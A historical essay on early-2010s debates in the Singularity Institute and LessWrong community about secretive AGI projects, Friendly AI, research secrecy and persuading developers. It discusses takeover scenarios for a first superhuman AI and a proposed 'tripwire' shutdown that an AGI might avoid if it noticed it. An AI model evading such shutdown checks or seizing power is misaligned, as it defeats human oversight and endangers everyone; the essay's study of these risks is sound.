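# The Friendly AI community and secretive AGI projects: the early LessWrong debates and what followed

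## The Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the AGI projects of the early 2010s

In the early 2010s a loose community of researchers, donors and forum members argued about what to do if somebody else was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual tasks a person can. Many of them expected such a system to be disastrous unless its builders first worked out how to give it the right goals. The community's three centres were the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in California; LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of essays by the institute's lead researcher; and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. None of them had the money or staff to build AGI. A few companies had more of both and were beginning to try, and some of these disclosed very little about their methods. The community had to decide whether to compete with such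 projects, talk to them, expose them or leave them alone.

### The institutions and their money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then about twenty years old, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Its original mission was to build a safe advanced AI itself. It later turned to the safety problems that anybody's advanced AI would raise, though Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not determine when. The institute still hoped to build a safe AI in February 2011, when its staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell in an interview that they were laying the groundwork for such a project. They said that with the right team it could cost several million dollars a year.

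Karnofsky (2011) recorded the Singularity Institute's total costs as about $500,000 a year and its income over the past year as $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from one donor, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned around $80,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. *SIAI* (2011), a would-be donor's review of the institute's tax filings, reported heavy reliance on a few large gifts, where the donor had expected many small ones, and reserves too small to cover a year's spending. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013.

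LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford helped to start in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily about reasoning, probability and AI, and those essays became the starting point for LessWrong, which the Singularity Institute launched in 2009. By 2012 one member counted more than 13,000 users and ten million visits, and wondered whether most American programmers had heard of the danger from AI. The number of visits isn't enough to show that they had, since regulars visit a forum many times, but LessWrong clearly reached far more people than the institute could employ.

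The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from the entrepreneur James Martin to Oxford. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the grant was enough to pay a few people for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, remembers three salaried researchers besides the director early on, and a main focus on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became the main focus by accident. Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival in 2009, the chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and the institute hired its technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the school's direct funding ended in 2012. New donors replaced it.

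### Why it mattered who came first

The community's alarm about other people's projects rests on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than any human at intellectual tasks would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and others expected a "hard takeoff", a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI too fast for people to react to. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, which Burden quotes, the first self-improving AI to pass the human level would at least potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

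Its goals would determine what it did with that power. In Yudkowsky's usage, a Friendly AI is one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity and benevolent. The community called any other AI unfriendly, even if it was not hostile. Bostrom's standard illustration is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory because its instructions give it no reason not to.

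If both halves of the argument hold, the future depends on the goals of a single system, and therefore on how careful the first team to finish is. A careful team a month behind would achieve nothing, and nobody could learn from the first team's mistake and try again. The community thought this set AGI apart from ordinary dangerous technologies, where a careless company mostly harms its own customers and regulators catch up afterwards.

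Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director in 2011, tried to make the case with fewer assumptions. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), he and Salamon did not assume that computers would keep getting faster at the old rate, or that faster computers would mean faster thought. The speed of takeoff remained in dispute. The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of the Oxford institute, expected a more gradual rise than Yudkowsky did, and their long exchange, which MIRI published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), did not bring them to agreement. The disagreement matters a good deal for strategy because in a gradual rise many projects improve side by side, their makers have time to copy one another's safety measures, and no single team's carelessness determines the outcome.

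People at Oxford were also less sure than people in California. Armstrong described the difference in a comment under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series on strategy that Muehlhauser began on LessWrong in 2012. The Oxford researchers had estimated the probability that AI was possible this century, that takeoff would be rapid if AI came, and that a rapid takeoff would lead to doom. Most of their figures lay between 20 and 80 per cent, and Armstrong said the product came to somewhere between 10 and 20 per cent (three steps at 50 per cent each would give 12.5 per cent). He was quoting from memory, and the numbers were guesses to begin with. Even so, someone could doubt every step of the argument and still think the risk large enough to worry about a stranger's AGI project.

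### The projects in view

A secretive project can hide its existence, how its system works, how capable the system is, or what risks its own staff see in it. The projects the community discussed differed a lot in which of these they hid, and one may never have existed.

OpenCog was the least secretive of these projects. It was an open-source effort to combine many reasoning techniques in one system, led by Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term AGI. The Singularity Institute listed Goertzel as its director of research in 2009. The worry about OpenCog was that its developers, who published everything and thought the danger smaller than Yudkowsky did, might succeed, rather than that they were hiding something.

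It was harder to tell what DeepMind was doing. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and it released no product for more than three years. The machine-learning researcher Braun (2014), in *What is going on with DeepMind and Google?*, described it as "practically in stealth mode since its beginning" and had heard of it only because someone asked what this company with so much money was up to. Its founders' ambitions were public, however. Hassabis spoke in January 2011 at the Oxford institute's first conference on AI. Legg posted a forecast at the end of that year that gave 2025 as the single most likely date for human-level AGI, and told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was the number one risk of the century. He also feared that once mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

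Legg had published an alternative to the Singularity Institute's strategy. In a blog post that LessWrong members later shared under the heading *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg called a single, centrally coordinated effort at a provably correct design a bet on one horse. Legg thought it better to fund several promising teams, drop those that stalled, develop general ideas about safety in the background, and start making a design safe once one team was making serious progress. Outsiders therefore knew that DeepMind existed, what it was for and roughly what one founder thought of the risk, but not its methods or how far it had got. Some people close to the community knew more, since Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had both invested. Tallinn's fund ended up with about 1 per cent, by Tallinn's account in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Google bought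 the company in January 2014.

Google already had AGI staff. In a May 2011 conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up, Tallinn referred to Moshe Looks as the lead AGI developer at Google and quoted a remark Looks had made at the Oxford conference. Three months earlier, the Singularity Institute's staff had told Karnofsky that a friend of the community had joined "Google's AGI team" and that another might follow. The notes don't give the team's size, budget or method. The staff presented the hire to Karnofsky, a potential recommender, as a sign that serious people took the community seriously, though on their own theory it was also a sign that a very rich company was working on a dangerous technology.

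Vicarious, a Californian start-up, attracted more attention. Its press release of 21 August 2012 announced $15 million from investors led by Good Ventures, the investment firm of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Thiel's Founders Fund also took part. Vicarious (2012) described software that interprets photographs and videos "in a manner similar to humans", credited this to a "Recursive Cortical Network", and said the long-term goal was to build machine intelligence. It did not explain how the network worked. In the LessWrong thread *Strong AI startup raises $15M*, a reader who could not find the network's name anywhere outside the press release asked "why the secrecy?", and another doubted that the description had anything to do with general intelligence.

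The funding also prompted a LessWrong post, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, whose writer admitted to "being very scared". The writer imagined that Vicarious's $15 million would set off a wave of $450 million for similar projects over ten years. If a third of that paid for basic research, at about $100,000 per person per year, it would buy 1,500 person-years of work on AGI by people with every incentive to hurry. The first commenter to reply pointed out that some 10,000 researchers already worked in AI and related fields, so the whole ten-year wave would add less than two months of the field's existing work. Another commenter answered that ordinary machine learning had little to do with AGI, and a third said that machine learning seemed to be uncovering quite general ways of learning. Later events supported the last commenter. The boom in neural networks began the same year, and by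 2023 Burden could describe the language models that came out of it as approaching general-purpose systems. A watch-list of companies that used the word AGI would therefore have missed some of the important work.

Most of the later positions appear in rough form in the rest of the thread. One prolific commenter proposed an open-source project that would attract altruistic programmers and leave commercial rivals with nothing to sell. The same person suggested that programmers refuse to work on unsafe AGI, that employees unsure what they were building have a confidential hotline to call, and that volunteers campaign until funding a project without a safety plan became a public-relations disaster. Another member objected to the open-source plan, arguing that AGI was like a program that could turn any laptop into a nuclear-scale bomb, and that giving everybody a copy would not make anyone safer.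 When someone raised sabotage, nearly everyone who replied rejected it, some on principle and some because it would ruin the community's reputation. The best practical objection was that nobody would know whom to stop, since any given project would probably fail and a team that knew its AI was unfriendly would not switch it on, and that attacks would only drive the work underground.

The vaguest fear was of a secret project run by the American military or an intelligence agency, for which there was no evidence. The post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* asked why Yudkowsky thought a body as small as MIRI could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. It quoted his 2011 remark that "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing", though he allowed that this might change over the next few decades. A commenter on the post named the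 National Security Agency, along with Google and hedge funds, among the rivals that MIRI and its friends would have to outrun. People reasoned that an agency with money, computers and a habit of secrecy would try to build AGI if it thought it could. The suspicion was hard to refute because such a project would hide its existence, but that was no reason to believe it.

### The questions Muehlhauser listed

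Muehlhauser turned these worries into a list of open problems in 2011 and repeated much of it in *AI Risk and Opportunity* the following year. One of the two entries that bear directly on other people's projects was how people trying to reduce the risk should interact with governments and corporations. Muehlhauser saw both as possible funders and possible threats: companies would resist attempts to slow the riskier kinds of research, and governments might nationalise AI groups, including safety researchers, as AGI drew near. *AI Risk and Opportunity* also asked whether the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government held any lessons.

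The other was about which problems were safe to discuss at all. Much of the work needed for a Friendly AI was dual-use, meaning it would help people build both safe and unsafe AI, and Muehlhauser thought that research on safe designs would help the unsafe kind in particular. Yet if nobody did the work, only unsafe AI could be built. In 2012 Muehlhauser extended the worry to strategy, and wondered whether even discussing government intervention might be an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Armstrong saw little point in restricting discussion of most problems, because so much was already in print. The Singularity Institute's staff were more cautious, and had told Karnofsky that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI could work directly against their mission.

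Five answers to these questions competed over the next few years. The Singularity Institute wanted to build a Friendly AI before anyone built another kind, and to keep the dangerous parts of the research private. Others thought that most AGI developors had never encountered the argument, and wanted to persuade them. Goertzel and the open-source camp wanted AGI developed in public, where many people could find its faults and no single owner could control it. Some wanted to alert governments and voters, despite the objection that a government that understood what AGI could do might start its own project. The remaining hope, for projects kept secret from all these groups, was that an insider would reveal them.

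## The case for building Friendly AI first and in private

Before building a self-improving AI, the Singularity Institute planned to work out the theory of how to give it goals that would stay good for humanity.

The institute's leaders differed over how literally to take this. Yudkowsky usually talked as if the institute, or a group very like it, would build the first Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less sure that it should, and in early 2013 the two compromised on new bylaws, which Muehlhauser described in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). The institute would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build a smarter-than-human AI itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary, and noted that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of building one first. Yudkowsky still summed up the mission that October as "just go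 do it", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The strong form of the plan, which critics attacked, was therefore mostly Yudkowsky's.

### Why one group might be enough

The main published argument for the plan is Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy, such as an agreement that nobody will ever build dangerous AI, fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most of a large group, such as AI researchers or a legislature. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to finish a particular task. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies were hopeless. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes work, but that they take decades and most political movements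 fail. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing global politics.

A local strategy is easier, but Yudkowsky said that whether it would work depends on what AI turns out to be like. If the first advanced AIs can't do catastrophic damage alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs could hold off a few hostile ones, then a majoritarian strategy is enough. Researchers would copy one another's successes, the law would require them to report how they keep their systems safe, and most AIs would be Friendly.

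Now suppose that the first AI to pass some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can stop any later hostile AI if it is Friendly. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect. In that case it makes no difference what most researchers do. Somebody has to get Friendly AI right once, at the first attempt, before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard. (He also described a world in which one hostile AI can kill everyone and no Friendly AI can prevent people from building it. Nothing works there, because people keep dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up.)

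Yudkowsky bet on the first-mover effect because he expected sudden jumps in intelligence. He compared these to the start of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added layers of uranium and graphite slowly and steadily. As long as each fission caused less than one further fission on average, any reaction died out. With the 57th layer, the average reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity began to double every two minutes. An AI's improvements to itself might behave in the same way. A small change by its builders could raise the average number of further improvements each one leads to from 0.9994 to 1.0006, and the process would then accelerate instead of dying out.

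The analogy establishes that slow progress by researchers is little guide to how fast a finished AI would improve, but not that the improvement would be fast. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 rounds, which the reactor completed in two minutes because each round lasted a tenth of a second. If an AI needed a day of experiments for each round, the same doubling would take more than three years, and other groups would have time to catch up or intervene.

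Yudkowsky answered this kind of doubt by arguing that assuming a sudden jump is the cautious choice. If a group prepares for a jump and none comes, it can switch to helping the majority build Friendly AIs, and its technical work is still useful. A group that has prepared only for slow growth has no second chance if a jump comes. This is a good argument for doing the technical work early, but a weaker one for doing it privately, since a group that has spent years withholding results and trying to finish first would be in a poor position to organise cooperation afterwards.

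He also thought that delay favoured careless developers. More computing power lets people build an AI by brute force with less understanding, but it doesn't help them make it Friendly. He didn't expect governments to solve this problem by restricting hardware, because computers were already everywhere. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, likewise described promoting Friendly AI as the institute's primary approach and said a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce.

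The theory had to come before the building for a related reason. Programmers can't count on monitoring, rewriting or overpowering a system much smarter than they are, so they can't launch it and fix its goals later. They need an AI that doesn't want to harm anyone in the first place. Yudkowsky thought other precautions might help but couldn't replace that one.

### What to keep private

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and other countries can watch for the plants that make them. AI has no such bottleneck. In his chapter for the book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky wrote that the world was separated from dangerous AI "only by missing knowledge". If that is true, publishing some of that knowledge could help someone build dangerous AI, much as shipping enriched uranium could help a country build a bomb.

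The institute's actual policy was milder than this suggests. In January 2013 a LessWrong member asked Muehlhauser why it kept any research secret, given that it wanted other people to use its safety methods. Muehlhauser answered that the institute decided case by case. It planned to discuss low-risk questions in public, and Yudkowsky was already writing a series of posts on open problems in Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to decide whether to publish one particular result. So there was a procedure for deciding, but no rule that an outsider could have used to predict the decision. (In 2018 MIRI went much further and made most new results private by default.)

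The same member asked why anyone should expect the institute's design to be ahead of its rivals'. Muehlhauser said it probably wouldn't be, though the institute could try. This admission is awkward for the plan, because if the institute was behind, withholding a result would slow a rival only until the rival found it independently. The rival might then finish first without having seen the institute's safety work. His answer was to build relationships with the leading AGI researchers and share safety work with them, while watching for information hazards.

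Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and a regular on LessWrong, had proposed a simpler rule in 2011, that people who wanted to do Friendly AI research should stick to topics that were not dual-use. Two of Dai's examples of safe topics, which are of little use to somebody who only wants a powerful AI, were metaethics (what moral claims mean and what could make them true) and metaphilosophy (what philosophical problems are and how anyone makes progress on them).

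Dai's clearest example of a dual-use topic was logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. An AI with limited time needs to do this whatever its goals are, so a solution would help every AGI project. Decision theory, the study of how agents should choose actions, was dual-use to a lesser extent. People could in principle work on such topics and hide the results, but Dai doubted that the community could keep secrets well enough to stop them leaking fairly quickly.

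The rule excludes too much. Yudkowsky had said in a talk that same year that building a Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of AGI in general, and that only a small part of the necessary knowledge is specific to Friendliness. On that view, nearly all the work is dual-use, and someone who avoids it can't finish the theory. The institute's best-known technical work was in decision theory, and LessWrong members had done a good deal of it in the open. Dai thought those public discussions, which a strict ban would have prevented, had produced real progress and had attracted people whom the institute later took on as research associates.

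### The exchange of January 2013

In January 2013, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, two LessWrong members who took the risk from AI seriously, questioned the plan to work out the theory before building an AGI. Most AGI teams weren't waiting for a theory but combining whatever techniques seemed to work, as OpenCog did. A team like that would probably finish before one that insisted on proving its design safe. Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to keep working on the theory, but they also wanted some effort to go into imperfect safety measures that would suit the systems people were actually building.

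They made the point with illustrative numbers. Suppose the search for a complete theory has a 10 per cent chance of producing a fully safe method, while a more modest programme has a 40 per cent chance of producing a method that is 40 per cent safe. The chances of a good outcome are then:

- complete theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- modest programme: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

The modest programme wins, although the method it produces is more likely than not to fail.

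For this to be right, "40 per cent safe" has to mean a 40 per cent chance that everything goes well from the moment the system is switched on until the danger has passed. The comparison also ignores whether either method would be ready in time, which favours the theory, since Fox and Sotala expected it to arrive late. The result is sensitive to the numbers, and the two programmes would tie at 0.10 if the modest method were only 25 per cent safe. If the institute could afford both, and their chances of success were independent, the combined chance would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.244, so the case for spreading the effort doesn't require the modest programme to be better.

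Yudkowsky's reply was aimed at the second 40 per cent. A self-improving AI rewrites its own code again and again, and any rewrite might accidentally change its goals. If each modification carries an independent probability p of going wrong, the probability of at least one failure in n modifications is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a very small p doesn't stay small for long. With p at one in a million:

| Number of modifications | Chance of at least one failure |
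| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% |
| 1,000,000,000 | practically 100% |

In the last row the chance of getting through safely is about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. To have a 40 per cent chance of getting through a billion modifications safely, a system would need a failure rate of less than one in a billion per modification. Yudkowsky thought that people who were content with rough safety would never examine a design closely enough to discover this, and would believe they had a 40 per cent chance when they had almost none. He wanted a design in which the modifications didn't carry separate chances of failure, and he thought this might be possible because a computer chip behaves so predictably.

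His formula assumes that failures are independent, that the risk stays the same from one modification to the next, and that nobody, including the AI, can notice a mistake and undo it. A system that became better at checking its own changes would break the second assumption. If the risk started at one in a million and halved after every thousand modifications, the total risk would never exceed 0.2 per cent. Yudkowsky was thinking of a billion modifications, but the same failure rate would be tolerable if people could still step in after the first thousand.

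Fox and Sotala were picturing one large risk that a method wouldn't work, while Yudkowsky was picturing a very long series of small risks. The same system could face both. Yudkowsky's argument gives a good reason to ask anyone with an informal safety method what happens to it under repeated self-modification, but it doesn't show that every informal method has a fixed failure rate. A proof that removed the small risks would still leave the large risk that the proof was wrong.

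### Leaks, rivals and accidents

Dai had never liked the plan. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) dates the disagreement to 2004, when Dai urged the institute to put more resources into publicising the dangers and preparing to enhance human intelligence. In 2011 Dai made a longer case for enhancement, arguing that humans seem at best just barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the same ability were also enough to build a Friendly one. Dai suggested that it might be better to produce more geniuses, through cloning or embryo selection, and to try to delay AI until they had grown up.

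One commenter in the 2011 thread answered that commercial and political pressure would produce an unfriendly AI within a few decades, before any such generation could do much. Dai replied that a Friendly AI probably wouldn't be ready in time either, and that trying to build one had drawbacks of its own. People are competitive, so an announced attempt would give others a reason to start. Unless the builders had nearly perfect secrecy and security, their ideas and code would reach people who cared less about safety. The builders might also create an unfriendly AI by accident, and working on an AI would make it hard for them to campaign against AI.

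Yudkowsky had already written in his chapter that he expected enhancement to be slower than AI, comparing it to inflating a bird to the size of a 747 instead of building the aeroplane. He rejected any strategy that would end in disaster if AI came first. If AI proved much harder than enhancement, he thought, working on Friendly AI would have done no harm.

Dai disputed this last step. If unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder, then work on Friendly AI takes people and money away from enhancement, which might otherwise have come first, and makes it more likely that unfriendly AI does. In 2025, a commenter replied to Dai that enhancement might just lead to the same outcome sooner, because existing geniuses mostly don't work on Friendly AI and have probably done more for the unfriendly kind.

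Of the four drawbacks, provoking rivals is the hardest to demonstrate. The same commenter doubted that Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat the institute, and guessed that he saw the institute as a safety outfit with no prospect of building powerful AI. That seems plausible, given that the institute's income was well under a million dollars a year. But if the institute had begun to look likely to succeed, it would have alarmed rivals much more, and its files would have been more worth stealing.

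Dai thought that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by mistake first rises and then falls as the builders become more capable. A weak team can't build anything dangerous, and a superb team might build the AI and get its goals right. The danger is greatest with teams in between, which are good enough to make an AGI but not good enough to make it safe. A donor who turned a weak team into a middling one would therefore have increased the risk.

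### Who would check the work

In late 2011 Dai asked the institute how talented a team would have to be before its attempt did more good than harm. Carl Shulman, a researcher there, doubted that talent was the right thing to measure, because talent makes both good and bad results more likely. Shulman cared more about the members' honesty in reasoning, their motives and the culture they worked in. He also thought the team should find out whether a robust theory was feasible at all, start with the problems most relevant to Friendliness and least relevant to AGI, and write code only after that.

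If a credible team looked likely to form, Shulman planned to monitor and influence who joined it, how its culture developed and what information its members saw. A main reason for assembling a small team was to have one that would actually abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. If that worked, most failed attempts would end with no AI instead of an unfriendly one.

This is a serious answer to the accident objection, probably the best anyone at the institute gave. But it works only if the team can tell when it has failed, and Dai's next comment raised this problem. In a passage that Karnofsky (2012) later quoted in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Dai feared that a team would prove its design safe and that the proof, or its definition of safety, would turn out to be wrong. Cryptographers regularly make this kind of mistake, even after decades of practice. Dai knew the field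 firsthand, having published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for secure remote logins.

Someone in the thread objected that proofs of an algorithm's correctness don't fail nearly as often. Dai replied that people can test algorithms, which weeds out the bad ones, and can define correctness precisely, but can do neither for Friendliness. Another participant thought that a team of people like themselves would be very unlikely to produce an unfriendly AI, because they could tell when they understood something and when they didn't. That may have been true, but outsiders couldn't check it.

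In May 2012, Karnofsky published a critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. It centred on the lack of outside checks. He asked readers to imagine that a hundred of the most intelligent and relevantly experienced people in the world had reviewed the institute's apparently airtight argument for its AI's goals. If the institute then switched the AI on, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when people can't try them out, see what goes wrong and adjust, and the institute was preparing to make what he called "the world's largest bet" on a theory that nobody could test first.

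He found the same weakness in the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to prove itself by achieving something outsiders would recognise. Its supporters seemed to him to attribute disagreement to their critics' inferior rationality. In 2009 the institute had also lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. The theft matters because the group proposes to guard dangerous information, though it has no bearing on whether a theory of Friendliness is correct.

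As a remedy, Karnofsky suggested that the institute develop harmless innovations, preferably ones it could sell. This conflicted with its publication policy, because the more useful a result was for building AGI, the less willing the institute was to share it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it was withholding important discoveries or had made none.

Karnofsky also thought the institute was preparing to build the wrong kind of system. He distinguished an agent, which works out the action that best serves some goal and then carries it out, from a tool, which only displays that action for a person to accept or ignore. Google Maps, for example, ranks routes but doesn't try to trick anyone into taking them. He argued that an AGI that worked like this would let people run experiments, and might help them solve the problem of Friendliness so well that all earlier theory became irrelevant.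 Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine for answering questions needs goals, since it has to decide what to think about. Karnofsky found this vague and complained that it didn't explain why ordinary software works without goals.

Others had told Karnofsky that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He answered that a programmer that reckless wouldn't apply a theory of Friendliness either. This is a strong objection to developing the theory and then handing it to other developers. It is a much weaker objection to building first, because Yudkowsky wanted a careful group to finish before a reckless programmer could.

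Muehlhauser read Karnofsky's draft before publication and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour and also thought its new leadership was an improvement. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both published longer responses later that year.

The institute moved more slowly toward openness about strategy. Supporters had asked in 2011 for the minutes of its board meetings, and Muehlhauser had refused because the staff would have to explain every decision or face a wave of criticism for the ones that looked arbitrary. He expected to learn more from one hour with the theoretical computer scientist Paul Christiano and one with Bostrom than from four hours writing up his thinking on a subject for LessWrong. Salamon said that discussing strategy in detail would alienate some of the forum's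 members and some of the institute's own supporters. These are ordinary reasons for discretion, but they meant that only a handful of friends could check the institute's thinking. One commenter objected that a group trying to build a superintelligence was offering the public nothing except "trust us", and that a group with bad intentions would have to say the same.

When Dai reopened the argument in 2025, a defender of the plan said its supporters would have used the AI to end the danger only if they had solved the problem, checked the solution several times and settled through some fair process who would govern the result. If they didn't solve it, they would have built nothing. Dai replied that such checking "can't be trusted when you're a small team aiming for speed and secrecy", and asked what fair process could be compatible with either. The question mattered because the plan's Friendly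 AI would have had the power to reshape the world. Dai's post originally described the aim as taking over the world, but Dai softened the wording after other members objected.

The defender thought that Dai's standard would rule out even well-founded confidence, since an expert can know that a system is secure against certain attacks even though plenty of amateurs have been wrong about their own encryption. Dai wanted something closer to the way the American standards agency NIST chooses encryption algorithms, by publishing the candidates and inviting everyone to break them. For an AGI, Dai had in mind thousands of first-rate researchers working over years or decades. The institute could not have arranged that without publishing its design, which anyone who wanted to build an AGI could then have read.

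## The case for persuading AGI developers

Muehlhauser himself doubted that the Singularity Institute would be ahead of its rivals. If a rival was going to build AGI first, the outcome would depend on how careful that rival was. The institute was a small charity that couldn't outbuild Google, but it could still talk to Google's researchers. Several people close to the institute concluded that it should win over AGI developers and give them safety measures they could use.

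### Tallinn's exchange with Karnofsky

Jaan Tallinn made this case to Karnofsky in May 2011. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records their exchange, which began with a call and continued by email until late June. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

In Tallinn's experience, AI developers often didn't know there was a problem. He thought pointing it out was by far the institute's most important contribution, and said developers who did know had often learned of it through the institute's work. Moshe Looks of Google had told the Oxford conference that AI developers should "listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says, even if it's annoying" to admit he was right. Tallinn's account was one investor's impression, from an unknown number of conversations. But if it was correct, persuasion was worth trying, since warning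 developers would take much less work than building an AGI before they did.

Karnofsky asked whether the institute should raise awareness or develop tools. Tallinn said tools were clearly worth more, giving the example of a "tripwire" that automatically shuts an AGI down if it behaves in ways its builders don't expect. The AGI must not notice the tripwire, presumably because it could then avoid setting it off. Karnofsky compared this work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. Tallinn, who put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, answered that someone with a terminal disease doesn't wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure.

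Amodei doubted that anybody understood the danger well enough to build tools for it. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that the bomb might look very different from what they imagined, so trying to defuse it might set it off. This objection is stronger against building tools than against raising awareness. A developer who knows there may be a danger can at least watch for it, but a tripwire designed for the wrong kind of AI may only give its owner a false sense of security.

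In the emails, Karnofsky questioned whether developers needed persuading. He expected them to build what he later called tools, because software that leaves action to people is useful and fairly safe. He thought a sensible owner wouldn't let a very powerful system loose, and a greedy one would use it to take over the world.

Tallinn thought competition would weaken this caution. Groups with rival systems would want theirs to predict better and to spend less time idle, including time spent waiting for a human to respond. Software teams are also always short of programmers, so a team with a half-finished AGI would be tempted to put it to work on its own code. The developers worth persuading were those who would take a risk because they were in a hurry or hadn't understood it. Karnofsky expected few of them and Tallinn expected many. Neither had much evidence, and by the end Karnofsky thought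 they disagreed less about computers than about how people would use them.

### Armstrong and the fear of false reassurance

Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford, took a similar position in 2012 when answering the questions in *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He thought Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time. He also expected attempts to stop people from building dangerous AI to fail, but thought a company might accept an offer to help make its AI safer, especially if the offer came with useful advice. He therefore thought the community needed tools to offer developers, and couldn't just keep "nagging them". For the moment, he would give away any information that made AI safer, but he said a different policy might be necessary later.

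One thing Armstrong hoped to offer was a design for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. He wanted projects that would otherwise build a dangerous AGI to build an oracle instead, but he didn't want to start new oracle projects. People could run experiments with an oracle that they couldn't run with an AI that acted on its own. There might also be a period when everyone could see that superintelligence was possible and was still alive to respond.

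Wei Dai replied that an oracle would be easy to turn into an unfriendly AI but hard to turn into a Friendly one, because its builders would still have to work out what is good. Once the knowledge of how to build oracles spread, he argued, somebody would fail to contain one or would deliberately turn it into an agent. Armstrong saw no drawback to steering an unsafe project towards building an oracle. The reply was that doing so would have a drawback if the right course was to persuade the project not to build AGI at all.

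Another participant added that safety guidelines for oracles might make it harder to argue against AGI in general. Armstrong conceded that this was possible, but said that in his experience getting AGI researchers to admit that there might be safety issues was "over 90% of the battle". The participant thought it depended on what the researchers admitted. If they came to believe that following some guidelines would solve the safety problem, they might be worse off than if they had never heard of it.

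If Armstrong was right, researchers who admitted the problem would accept more demanding precautions as they learned more, and a company that had adopted one guideline would be easier to persuade of the next. If the critic was right, the company would adopt the guidelines, consider the matter settled and continue at the same speed, telling anyone who asked it to stop that it already took safety seriously. Under either view, companies would make more public statements about safety and hire more safety staff, so neither change could settle the dispute. A better test is whether a company will take a precaution that delays its work by months or loses its lead over a rival.

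Armstrong's experience doesn't help much with that test. He had met many researchers who wouldn't admit the problem, which is good evidence that the first step is hard. But few people had reached the later steps, so his experience is much weaker evidence that those are easy.

### Ways of reaching researchers

The institute already held an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, which Tallinn valued as a place to spread these ideas. Armstrong was helping to organise a joint conference with AGI researchers, and wanted to draw them into the community socially as well as give them papers to read. Such gatherings later grew. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) reported "very encouraging progress" and credited new organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, which had brought leading AI researchers together to discuss research agendas, standards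 and ethics.

Investment was another way to reach developers. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind, and investors can expect access to a company's founders. Armstrong suggested that competing companies own shares in one another, so that each would lose less if another finished first. He also suggested that investment funds require the companies they backed to disclose their AI work. Either arrangement would need the agreement of companies and investors who weren't yet worried. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* warned that a wave of new funding might pay for AGI research without strong incentives for safety.

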